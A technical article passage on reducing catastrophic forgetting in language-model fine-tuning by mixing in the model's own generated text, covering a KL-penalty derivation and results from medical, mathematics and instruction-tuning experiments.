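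Examples that still have no usable trace can stay in the data if they are marked as non-thinking, as in Qwen3's training. The model can then learn the hospital's codes without learning to skip its reasoning elsewhere. For the kidney tumour, though, it is better to add the missing pathology result to the question.

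## A reasoning model trained on medicine, with its own text mixed in

A model can also forget when every new example contains reasoning, if another model wrote that reasoning. Bansal and Sanghavi fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B on about 32,000 medical questions, with traces and answers that other models had helped to write. The model improved at medicine, but its AIME score fell from 45.0% to 35.8%. They then repeated the training and mixed in an equal number of texts that the original model had generated from an empty prompt. This time it scored 51.7% on AIME and also did better on the medical tests.

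### From a KL penalty to ordinary training text

Ideally, the hospital's model would learn the medical answers and otherwise stay the same. One way to express this is to add a penalty to the loss:

loss on the medical examples + λ KL(p₀‖p)

Here p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so

KL(p₀‖p) = Σ p₀(x) ln [p₀(x)/p(x)] = Σ p₀(x) ln p₀(x) − Σ p₀(x) ln p(x)

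The sum containing ln p₀(x) depends only on the original model, so training can't change it. What remains is the average of −ln p(x) over texts drawn from the original model. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

−ln p(x) = −Σ ln p(x_t | x_<t)

which is the usual next-token loss. Trainers can therefore generate texts with the original model, add them to the dataset and train as normal. On average, the loss on these texts equals the KL divergence plus a constant. The generated texts have no request to mask, so every token counts, and the mixing ratio takes the place of λ.

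In the earlier example with two possible tokens, the original model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gave them 0.5 each. On tokens sampled from the original model, the fine-tuned model's average loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693. The original model's own average loss, which is the constant, is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325. The difference between the two losses, 0.368, is the KL divergence.

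This penalty still lets the model gain new abilities. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives 10% of its probability to texts that the original would almost never write, and scales everything else down by a tenth. The divergence is only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats. It would be more than three times as large if the model instead cut a familiar kind of text from 10% of its output to 0.1%.

### Why the text has no effect at first

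At the start of training, the new model is identical to the original and the divergence is at its minimum, so the generated texts should not push the weights in any direction. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training changes the weights, confirms this. Averaged over the model's own texts, it is

Σ p(x) ∇ ln p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇ 1 = 0

because ∇ ln p is ∇p/p, and because probabilities always add up to 1. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, use this identity to explain why a model learns nothing, on average, from unaltered samples of its own output.

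In the two-token example, the generated text's average push on the first token's score equals the token's original probability minus its current one. At the start, that is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If medical training lowers the current probability to 0.5, the push becomes 0.4 upward. The generated text therefore only counteracts changes that the medical examples cause.

The push is zero only on average over all possible texts, and a real dataset contains a limited number. If the first token comes up only eight times in ten samples, the push at the start is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and training begins to move the model towards 0.8. Further passes over the same texts push it the same way. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* suggests that this may be why a model that trains only on a fixed set of its own outputs can drift.

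One way to reduce this noise is to save the original model's probabilities for every possible next token and train on those instead of on the sampled token alone. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) derived the same link between next-token loss and KL divergence, and found that the full probabilities prevented forgetting better than sampled tokens did. But in *InstructReplay* (2026), which covers fine-tuning on facts, the better method depended on the setting.

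If the trainers filter the generated texts, the average update is also no longer zero at the start. For example, if they throw away half of the samples containing the second token, the first token's share rises from 0.9 to 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.95, and training moves the model towards that value. The trainers may want this, for instance if they are removing wrong answers, but the model then learns something new from the text as well as keeping its old behaviour.

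Sampling settings have a similar effect. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.6, the 0.9 in the example becomes 0.975. Another common setting, top-p, leaves out the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, the model samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Bansal and Sanghavi generated their texts at a temperature of 1.0 but with a top-p of 0.95, so training on those texts slightly discouraged rare tokens from the start.

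Such a push can be useful. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple had models answer about 10,000 programming problems with altered sampling settings, then trained each model on its own unchecked solutions. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and the score of the version that reasons at length rose from 66.1% to 68.2%.

### What an empty prompt produces

The derivation requires texts from the model's whole distribution. An empty prompt leaves the subject and kind of text open, whereas a question would limit the sample to answers to that question.

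Bansal and Sanghavi print the beginnings of two such texts. OLMo-1B, a small model that had only been pretrained, wrote about how the coronavirus pandemic had changed people's lives. R1-Distill-Llama-8B began with a remark about a publisher's imprint on a book and soon wrote "Wait, let me". Marek and colleagues tried the same with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Despite its instruction training, it still wrote the kinds of text found in pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, a history of the Cinderella story and the opening of a Python program.

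An empty prompt still doesn't fully represent how people use a model. Marek and colleagues point out that developers usually mask the user's request during instruction training, so the model may never have learned to write realistic requests. The text it generates from an empty prompt may therefore contain few questions followed by answers, and a small change on that text doesn't guarantee a small change in how the model answers a user.

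Rare subjects also get little protection. If one free text in a thousand is about organic chemistry, 32,000 texts include only about 32 of them. The penalty weights each ability by how often it appears in the model's free writing, which may have little to do with how much anyone needs it.

### Medical training with and without the mixture

The new examples came from *MedReason* (2025), a dataset designed to keep medical reasoning factually correct. *MedReason* took 32,682 questions and answers from seven medical collections and searched for links between each question and its answer in a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and their relations. The graph might link fever and a stiff neck to meningitis, for example, and meningitis to an antibiotic. Language models then turned these links into written reasoning. Bansal and Sanghavi put the reasoning between R1-Distill's usual trace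 markers, so its format matched the model's usual output, though its style differed.

Training took about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the medical data. The mixed run had the same number of steps but twice as much data, so the model saw each medical example about twice instead of four times. This reduced repetition alone could reduce forgetting somewhat.

The table gives scores in percent. The medical average covers MedQA, which has 1,273 medical exam questions, and two MedBullets tests of 308 questions each, one with four answer options and one with five. "Averaged weights" means the fine-tuned model's weights were averaged with the original model's, and the percentage is the original's share.

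| Training of R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Medical average | AIME | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| MedReason only | 48.1 | 35.8 | 81.8 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
| MedReason only, with LoRA | 47.0 | 34.2 | 82.0 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| Averaged weights, 50% | 51.9 | 40.0 | 83.2 | 44.7 | 43.9 |
| Averaged weights, 30% | 52.7 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 46.1 | 43.9 |
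| MedReason and the model's own medical answers | 46.9 | 40.0 | 82.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| MedReason and text from an empty prompt | 52.5 | 51.7 | 84.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 |

Each version of the model attempted the 30 AIME problems four times. Out of 120 answers, 54 were right before training, 43 after plain SFT and 62 after training on the mixture. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points on the same test with 16 attempts per problem. This kind of noise shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so the standard deviation with four attempts would be about 3.6 points for a single score and about 5 points for the difference between two scores.

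By this estimate, the 15.8-point gap between plain SFT and the mixture is about three standard deviations, which is fairly strong evidence that mixing helped. The 9.2-point fall after plain SFT is less certain, at just under two standard deviations. The mixture's 6.7-point gain over the original model could easily be luck.

The noise may be larger than this. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for single attempts at small mathematics tests. Averaging four attempts would reduce these to 2.5 to 7.5 points, and the paper recommends at least ten attempts. These estimates also leave out the randomness of training.

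Two studies give some reason to think that a rise above the original score could be real. Zhang, Bai and colleagues obtained small gains by training reasoning models on their own answers to programming problems. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) is closer to this case, because it trained models only on text generated from an empty prompt. Qwen2.5-0.5B temporarily improved at mathematics and code, but the effect varied between models.

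Plain SFT caused little forgetting on the other benchmarks, so the mixture had little to prevent. The MATH-500 score fell by 2.2 points, or 11 problems, and the LiveCodeBench score didn't fall. The evidence that the model lost reasoning ability comes mostly from AIME and GPQA-Diamond.

Mixing barely improved the score on GPQA-Diamond. The original model got 97 of the 198 questions right, the model fine-tuned without mixing got 86, and the one fine-tuned with mixing got 88. With so few questions, even the drop from 97 to 86 might be chance, but all the fine-tuned and merged models in the table scored at least 4.5 percentage points below the original, which makes a real loss more likely.

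GPQA's biology and chemistry questions are also closer to the medical examples than AIME problems are. As with the two modes in the chat-answer experiments, free text may have preserved the model's performance in mathematics while the medical examples changed how it answered science questions, but Bansal and Sanghavi did not test this.

### Why medicine improved too

Surprisingly, the mixed model learned more medicine than the model that trained only on medicine. Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that medical exam questions require both knowledge and the habit of checking one's reasoning. Plain SFT added knowledge but weakened the habit, while mixing preserved it. They measured self-correction by counting how often "Wait" appeared in each response to the medical tests. The average was 4.89 before training, 2.37 after plain SFT and 4.22 after training on the mixture.

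Most of that drop came from shorter responses. Their average length fell from 6,737 to 3,934 after plain SFT and to 5,645 with mixing. Relative to length, "Wait" appeared 0.73 times per thousand in the original model's responses, 0.60 in the plainly fine-tuned model's and 0.75 in the mixed model's. The word is also an uncertain sign of real checking, because the free texts are full of it and a model trained on them could keep writing it without finding any more mistakes.

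Another explanation is that the original model's responses were often cut off before they reached an answer. The medical tests stopped every response at 2,048 tokens, so the lengths above can't be in tokens. If they are in characters, the original model's responses averaged perhaps 1,700 tokens, and many probably hit the limit. Any training that shortened the responses would then raise the medical score even if the model learned no medicine. This could account for part of the rise from 41.6% to 48.1%, but not for the mixed model's still higher score, because that model wrote longer responses than the plainly fine-tuned one.

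The weight-averaging results support the idea that the original model's weights were still useful for medical questions. Giving them a 10% share in the average raised the medical score from 48.1% to 51.7%, and the score peaked at 52.7% with a 30% share. The gains fit the self-correction account, but four passes over the same medical examples may also have been too many, in which case averaging would help by undoing some of the excess training.

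### Other ways to stay close to the original

When the original model's share was 30%, weight averaging nearly matched mixing on medicine and AIME. Bansal and Sanghavi's main comparison uses equal shares, which makes mixing look further ahead. But choosing the share from these AIME scores would be risky. With the original's share at 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the AIME scores were 48.3%, 45.8%, 40.0%, 49.2% and 40.0%. There is no obvious reason for a 50% share to do so much worse than the shares on either side of it, so these jumps are probably noise.

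LoRA learned less medicine than full fine-tuning and did not protect the old abilities. Doubling its rank from 256 to 512 brought LiveCodeBench back to about 45% and GPQA-Diamond back to about 44%, but AIME fell slightly further and the medical average dropped to 44.9%. A penalty on the distance between the old and new weights might have done better, but it requires holding both models in memory, and Bansal and Sanghavi could not get this to work with their training software.

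Mixing in the model's own answers to the medical questions gave a lower medical score than plain SFT, probably because each question then had two competing responses. The original model also answered fewer than half of the medical test questions correctly, so many of the answers it wrote for training were probably wrong.

These answers also apply the penalty on medical questions, holding the model to its old behaviour where the trainers want it to change, and they don't directly protect its mathematical ability. Text the model generates from an empty prompt contains few of the MedReason questions, so it rarely conflicts with the medical training.

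The training software cut every text at 1,024 tokens, which affected both kinds of self-generated data. Many of the model's medical answers probably lost their conclusions. The penalty covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each free text, while the mathematics tests allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. If the AIME result is real, protecting the openings was enough to preserve much longer reasoning. Longer training texts might protect more, but nobody has tried them in this experiment.

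### OLMo-1B and its real pretraining data

Bansal and Sanghavi also tested the method on OLMo-1B because its pretraining data is public, so they could compare self-generated text with replaying the real data. That data contained little mathematics, and OLMo solved only 1.6% of GSM8K before fine-tuning. They trained it on MetaMathQA, a set of about 400,000 examples that rephrase and extend GSM8K's training questions. To see whether it kept its older abilities, they used the average of eight common-sense reasoning tests, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult tasks), MMLU, and AGIEval (a collection of exam questions).

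| Training of OLMo-1B | GSM8K | Average of older abilities | Common sense | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 29.5 | 50.4 | 25.6 |
| MetaMathQA only | 29.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 11.5 |
| With its own answers to the same questions | 19.7 | 25.1 | 43.0 | 14.8 |
| With real pretraining data | 15.1 | 24.7 | 46.7 | 10.7 |
| With text from an empty prompt | 29.3 | 28.2 | 47.0 | 23.2 |
| LoRA | 20.2 | 28.2 | 48.4 | 21.9 |
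| Penalty on weight changes | 28.4 | 27.3 | 47.4 | 18.9 |
| Averaged weights, 50% | 14.6 | 26.8 | 45.5 | 19.6 |

OLMo's own answers did much more damage here than in the medical experiment. It could solve almost none of the mathematics problems, so nearly all of those answers must have been wrong. Weight averaging also worked less well. Keeping the older abilities at 28.2% required giving the original model a 70% share, and the GSM8K score then fell to 3.3%. This fits the explanation for the medical result, since the original OLMo had no useful mathematical habits.

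The best mixture had one generated text for every two mathematics examples. Even one for every ten, or about 40,000 texts, raised the average score on the older abilities from 23.6% to 27.6%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. GSM8K stayed at 28.4%. With two generated texts for every mathematics example, the older abilities averaged 27.8%, but GSM8K fell to 22.5%. The number of training steps was fixed, so adding more generated text left fewer steps for mathematics.

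Temperature had less effect than the theory might suggest. At temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2, the average score on the older abilities stayed between 26.9% and 27.4%, and the GSM8K score stayed between 25.5% and 26.5%.

The run with real pretraining data used one pretraining text per mathematics example, so the fair comparison is with self-generated text at the same ratio. That mixture scored 27.4% on the older abilities and 26.0% on GSM8K, still well ahead of real data. But almost all of the advantage on older abilities comes from BIG-Bench Hard. On common sense, real data and the best mixture of self-generated text did about equally well, and MMLU and AGIEval scores barely changed in any run.

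Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that real pretraining data is too noisy. A related explanation is that a model never fits its pretraining data perfectly, so it keeps learning from real text during fine-tuning, whereas training on its own text mostly preserves its existing behavior.

Marek and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They pretrained a model with 205 million weights on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Real and self-generated data prevented forgetting equally well when the training matched the original model's full probabilities, and ordinary next-token loss was only slightly worse. They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits, and used OLMo 3's pretraining data because Meta has not released Llama's. Mixing in this text with next-token loss caused more forgetting than leaving it out, but matching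 the original model's full probabilities on it almost eliminated forgetting.

The choice of loss therefore seems to matter more for outside text than for text the model wrote itself. Even unfamiliar text can protect a model from forgetting if training only discourages changes in its predictions on that text. Ordinary next-token loss also trains the model to write the text. Self-generated data is safer with this loss because the model has little left to learn from it.

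Some forgetting may be unavoidable whatever data trainers mix in. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models of 6 million weights on mostly English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty based on self-generated text. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little spare capacity, and any improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text to make them cheap to run, so these models may have less room for a new subject.

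Both experiments by Bansal and Sanghavi also involve a single round of fine-tuning. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence. Before each new set, the current model generated 300 texts from a single starting token. These texts were among the most useful protections tested, but no single protection kept more than 8.1% of the answers by the end, compared with 1.2% for plain fine-tuning. Combining the generated texts with limits on changes to the model's predictions and weights, and merging a new LoRA add-on into the model after each set, raised this to 34.9%. Remembering thousands of separate answers is harder than keeping a general habit of reasoning, but a hospital that updates its model every month would still need to check the model's old abilities after each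 update.

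## Instruction-tuned models mixed with their own dialogues

The medical experiment did not show which features of a model's own text protect its old abilities. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Yourself*, examined this by varying the amount, source and content of the text they mixed in. Their models had learned to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning traces, so applying the results to reasoning models requires some extrapolation. The self-generated answers were also limited to 256 tokens, much too short for a full trace.

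### Inventing the questions as well as the answers

Earlier methods needed samples of the old data. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-synthesized rehearsal, which has three steps. First, the trainers give the original model two examples of an old task, and it generates a new question and answer of the same kind. The latest version of the model then answers the new question, and its answer replaces the first one. Finally, a clustering program sorts the results into 20 groups, and the trainers keep the examples nearest the centre of each group.

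Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on five tasks one after another and scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording the model's answer repeats in the same order. After the last task, the average score across all five was 19.0 without rehearsal, 50.3 when the model also trained on 10% of the real examples from earlier tasks, and 52.2 when it trained on the synthetic examples instead. Rehearsal did less to preserve general knowledge. The MMLU score of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned Llama, fell from 41.0% to 34.1% without rehearsal and to 37.1% with it.

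Sun and colleagues generate dialogues without the examples. They give a chat model an input that stops right after the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues with a request like one a user might write. They then send the request back in the normal way and save the answer. This method, called Magpie, doesn't work well with Llama 2 models, so they ask those models for questions about everyday life instead. They do not filter the results.

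The new training data was 10,000 examples, divided equally among answering questions, writing questions, judging sentiment, summarising and translating. The researchers added 10,000 self-generated dialogues (a 1:1 ratio) and ran ordinary SFT for three passes. Doubling the dataset meant that training took twice as many updates, but it still used each new example three times.

### How much the mixture preserved

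Sun and colleagues trained five models on new tasks, both with LoRA and with all weights trainable, and tested each on five benchmarks. Of the 50 scores, 49 were higher with the model's own dialogues mixed in than without them, and one was the same. With LoRA, for example, Llama 3 8B scored 75.8% on GSM8K before training, 65.6% after training on the new tasks alone, and 74.2% with its own dialogues mixed in. The dialogues gave the best or joint best result in about 40 cases, compared with using two public instruction datasets or freezing the model's lowest layers.

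The paper's abstract goes further and describes the mixed models as comparable to the originals, but its results support that only for some models and tests. In the table, AGIEval means questions from China's university entrance examination, and the last column shows the share of the loss that mixing prevented.

| Model and training | Test | Before | New tasks only | With own dialogues | Loss prevented |
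|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | GSM8K | 82.0 | 74.6 | 82.5 | all |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | IFEval | 74.1 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | GSM8K | 75.8 | 65.6 | 74.2 | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, all weights | GSM8K | 75.8 | 51.5 | 68.2 | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B, all weights | AGIEval | 39.0 | 19.9 | 29.8 | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | AGIEval | 39.0 | 25.2 | 29.7 | 33% |
| Llama 2 13B, LoRA | IFEval | 46.0 | 4.7 | 37.1 | 78% |
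| Llama 2 7B, all weights | IFEval | 44.6 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 56% |

Qwen2.5 kept nearly all of its original performance. Llama 3 8B stayed about nine points below its original AGIEval score however it was trained, and Llama 2 7B recovered only a little over half of its instruction following. There was little forgetting to prevent in many of the 50 comparisons. MMLU scores never fell by more than 2.7 points, and Llama 2's AGIEval scores were around 25% from the start, roughly the score from guessing among four options.

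The IFEval score probably collapsed because the model learned to answer everything briefly. Answers to the new tasks are often a word or a sentence, and a model that always answered this way would fail many of IFEval's conditions even if it had lost no knowledge. Self-generated dialogues would help just by showing longer answers. The public datasets did help, and the same Llama 2 model scored 26.8% with UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by ChatGPT.

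Mixing in the dialogues rarely lowered performance on the new tasks. The exception was Qwen2.5 with LoRA, whose ROUGE-L score fell from 53.2 without the dialogues to 49.8 with them.

When Sun and colleagues froze the lowest six layers of Qwen2.5, its GSM8K score fell to 57.7%, 17 points lower than with no protection against forgetting. Freezing layers had worked better for Zheng and colleagues, who proposed it after finding that early updates to the lowest layers undo a model's ability to use its old knowledge. In their test with invented biographies, it raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%.

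### The amount of text and the course of training

Sun and colleagues varied the mixing ratio from 0.25 to 1.75. GSM8K scores generally rose as they added dialogues, and the model's own dialogues gave better results than UltraChat at every ratio. Scores on the new tasks dropped sharply above 1.25, so Sun and colleagues recommend a ratio of 1:1. They attribute the drop to dilution, but if these runs also made three passes over the data, the model saw each new example equally often at every ratio. The larger number of dialogues may instead have kept the model too close to its old behaviour.

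They also tested Llama 3 8B on GSM8K every 40 updates up to update 240. Its score stayed almost flat when its own dialogues were mixed into the training data. The score declined steadily when the model trained on the new tasks alone, and moved up and down at a lower level when UltraChat was mixed in.

Surprisingly, when GSM8K's own training problems were mixed in, at about 0.7 for each new example, the score fell steeply, then climbed, but had not fully recovered by the end. Mixing in MathInstruct, another mathematics collection, was only slightly better than no mixing. Mathematics data therefore preserved the model's mathematical ability less well than general chat did, provided the model had written the chat itself.

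Sun and colleagues interpret the dip as the model forgetting its old approach and then learning a new one. That seems right, but the new approach may be worse. The solutions in GSM8K are terse and human-written, and a model that imitates them may leave out intermediate steps it would otherwise have written down. That would change how the model reasons, not only its formatting or tone.

### Dialogues written by other models

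To test whether it matters which model writes the dialogues, the researchers had five other models produce them and trained Llama 3 8B on each set in the same way, with LoRA. The second column gives the GSM8K score of the model that wrote the dialogues, where the paper reports one. The other scores are for Llama 3 8B after training.

| Writer of the dialogues | Writer's GSM8K | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval |
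|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dialogues | – | 65.6 | 64.7 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3 8B itself | 75.8 | 74.2 | 65.3 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | – | 72.8 | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.7 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.7 | 56.8 | 61.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 50.3 | 60.3 | 54.3 |

Mixing in dialogues improved instruction following, whichever model generated them. In mathematics, the fine-tuned model performed worse with dialogues from Qwen or Llama 2 than with no dialogues. On MMLU, dialogues from any other model made it perform worse than no dialogues.

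The 70B model's dialogues did nearly as well on GSM8K as the student's own, so the results don't show that only a model's own text works. The 1.4-point difference is about one standard error for a test of 1,319 questions, and the paper gives one score per setting. It is also hard to separate the effect of which model wrote the dialogues from the effect of that model's ability. Among the Llama models, the weaker the writer was at mathematics, the worse the student became. Only Qwen breaks this pattern, being better at GSM8K than the student and still harmful, so the case for familiarity over ability depends heavily on one result. UltraChat further complicates that case because it gave a GSM8K score of 70.1%, higher than dialogues from Llama 3.2 3B, a much closer relative of the student.

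Each model that wrote dialogues also made up its own questions, so the questions may explain part of the difference. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because when two models answered the same requests in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, the student's own answers still protected it from forgetting far better than the other model's did.

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* found a similar ranking without any new task, by training the small, pretrained-only Qwen2.5-0.5B on free text from four sources. The model's own text helped most, followed by text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with different training, helped less, and text from a Llama model of similar size was worst and often did harm. Ability clearly didn't decide the order. Neither did average probability. At a high sampling temperature, Qwen2.5-0.5B's own text and Llama's had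 about the same average surprisal under Qwen2.5-0.5B (9.10 and 9.01 nats per token), yet only its own text improved its reasoning. However, this experiment measured gains from extra training, which may not depend on the same factors as protection from forgetting.

Ding and Wang (2025) report a contrary result in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*. They prompted Llama 3 70B with the user-turn marker to generate 100,000 requests. Meta has not released the requests it trained the model on, but Ding and Wang reasoned that the generated ones should resemble them. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote three answers per request and scored all nine, and the highest-scoring answer went into the dataset. Ding and Wang then fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of these dialogues (83%) and medical questions (17%).

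| General data mixed with the medical data | Average of four general tests | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 39.00 | 23.34 |
| Best-chosen answers from three models | 39.21 | 23.29 |
| Llama's own answers, best of three | 39.06 | 23.06 |
| Llama's own answers, unselected | 38.81 | 23.11 |
| Evol-Instruct, the best public dataset | 38.81 | 22.30 |
| GenQA, the worst public dataset | 35.91 | 15.41 |

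Letting other models write some of the answers did no damage here. But the researchers don't say how many of the chosen answers came from Llama, and their learning rate was very low, at 10⁻⁶. They also give no medical scores and no result for medical data alone, so one can't tell how much medicine the model learned or how much forgetting there was to prevent. The table does show that the choice of general data can matter a great deal for mathematics.

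### Dialogues without mathematics

A model's own dialogues might protect its mathematics because some of them contain mathematics. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o label 2,000 of Llama 3 8B's dialogues and found 45 on mathematics, 17 on logic and 38 on programming, 5% altogether. For Qwen2.5 it was 11%. (Ding and Wang report a much larger share of such requests from Llama 3 70B, so the figure evidently depends on the model or on the labelling.)

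Even 5% might be enough, since Sheikh got strong protection from a similar share of a model's old mathematics solutions. So the researchers removed every dialogue in those three categories, cut the rest to 10,000 to keep the ratio at 1:1, and trained again. Llama 3 8B scored 73.7% on GSM8K, compared with 74.2% for the full set, and Qwen2.5 scored 82.3%, compared with 82.1%.

This is the most convincing experiment in the paper. GPT-4o may have missed some arithmetic in dialogues about, say, household budgets, but it's hard to believe that this arithmetic explains the whole result. A hospital using this method would not need to collect mathematics problems to keep its model good at mathematics.

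The replayed data can still cover too narrow a range of subjects. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to identify the stance of Chinese texts and tested it on four old tasks that none of the replayed data covered. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 points with replay of one other task. It rose by 1.1 points with replay of four other tasks, using questions and answers the model had written itself. Gains on the new task were nearly the same in all three cases.

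In a medical version of the experiment, the same model kept 96.0% of its previously correct answers when it rehearsed all four tasks, and 93.0% with the better of two fixed pairs. When the model knew the new task and chose its own pair, it kept 95.7%, though smaller models gained nothing from choosing. The result without mathematics is consistent with the need for variety. Sun and colleagues removed mathematics, logic and code, but about 95% of what Llama had written was about other things, so the remaining dialogues still covered a wide range.

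Such replay can reduce the gain on the new task if it displaces new examples. When Cho and colleagues kept the dataset at 256 rows and used 59 of them for replay, the worst loss on an old task shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain in medicine also shrank, from 1.2 to 0.5 points. With two runs per setting, these small differences are only suggestive.

### The style-drift argument

Sun and colleagues conclude that much of the forgetting comes from style. New examples have unfamiliar layouts, phrasing and punctuation, and training changes the weights to imitate them. These changes teach the model little about the task but disrupt its other abilities, which depend on the same weights. Adding text in the model's own style to the training data cancels this disruption.

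Their appendix turns this into a calculation. Let R be the loss on pretraining text, ω₀ the original weights, η the learning rate, and g_t the gradient on the new examples at update t. Each update moves the weights by −η g_t, so for small steps

forgetting ≈ −η Σ ∇R(ω₀) · g_t

The loss on old text rises when the two gradients point in opposite directions. (The paper gets the sign wrong in places, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The researchers assume that g_t splits into a style part and a content part at right angles to each other, and that self-generated text contributes nothing to the style part. Mixing in λ dialogues per new example then multiplies the average style part of each update by 1/(1 + λ), so a 1:1 mixture halves it.

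But a 1:1 mixture also doubles the number of updates. If training on the new tasks alone takes 100 updates with a style push of 1 each, the mixed run takes 200 updates with a push of 0.5 each, so the total push is 100 in both cases. By this calculation, mixing at a fixed number of passes should make no difference to the main term, but in the experiments it made a large difference.

Self-generated text has no effect at the very start of training, but once the weights have moved, it pushes them back, as the KL derivation in the medical section shows. The calculation leaves out this push, which opposes any change in how the model would write the dialogues, in style or content. The push can therefore explain the protection without assuming that style and content are separable. The appendix also reports no measurement of the style part. As a stand-in, it uses the gap between the original model's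 average loss on the new examples and on pretraining text, but unfamiliar facts also raise the loss on the new examples.

The experiments don't establish that style drift causes the forgetting either. They show that the model can keep its mathematical ability without practising mathematics, and that the source of the dialogues matters, but none of them changes a text's style while keeping its content the same. A direct test would have another model reword Llama's dialogues without changing their meaning, then check whether they still protect against forgetting. Sun and colleagues present style drift as one of several causes of forgetting.

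Independent evidence supports a slightly different claim, that training on surprising tokens causes forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on human-written programming solutions, and its scores on other tasks fell by an average of 35% relative to their starting values. They then excluded from the loss all tokens to which the original model gave a probability below 0.4, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total. The average fall was 0.2%, and the model became slightly better at the programming task, whereas ordinary training had made it slightly worse. The excluded tokens can be surprising because of their style or their content, so this result doesn't show which of the two causes forgetting.

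### Would a lower learning rate have done the same?

Sun and colleagues used a single learning rate for LoRA and a single one for full fine-tuning, so some of the forgetting they prevented might not have occurred at a lower rate. When Joshi and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools by plain SFT, the model trained with a gentler setting scored only 1.0 point lower on the new task and 9.3 points higher on old abilities.

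Cho and colleagues saw an even larger effect in Qwen3-1.7B, again without replay. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the rate Sun and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, the model got 2.1 points worse at the new task and kept only 33% of its previously correct answers on old tasks. At 10⁻⁷ it gained 12.0 points and kept 97%. Sun and colleagues' "new tasks only" scores are therefore a weak baseline until somebody repeats them at several rates, although the right rate depends on the model and the data, and theirs may have suited both. Their comparisons between kinds of dialogue are more reliable, because those runs shared a learning rate.

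Mixing may be worthwhile even where a low learning rate is enough to limit forgetting. In models with 6 million weights, Marek and colleagues found that halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates needed to reach the same level on the new data. With replay, they could train at a high rate and avoid most of the forgetting that normally comes with it. Generating the dialogues also takes time, however, which reduces the time saved.

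### When a little outside data is enough

Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, needed far less mixing and no self-generated text. He trained Flan-T5-Base, a model with only 250 million weights, to solve simple equations and measured how this changed its score on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

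| Training data | Equations | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 81.0 |
| Equations only | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| 15 equations per MultiNLI example | 11.7 | 83.8 |
| Equal numbers of each | 12.0 | 86.2 |

Mixing in about 6% MultiNLI examples was enough to prevent the collapse. But these examples came from MultiNLI's own training set, so they taught the tested skill directly, which is why the score ended above its starting point. They were also numerous. Over three passes through 392,702 equations, the model saw more than 78,000 MultiNLI examples, while the models in the dialogue experiments saw 30,000 dialogues, counting repeats.

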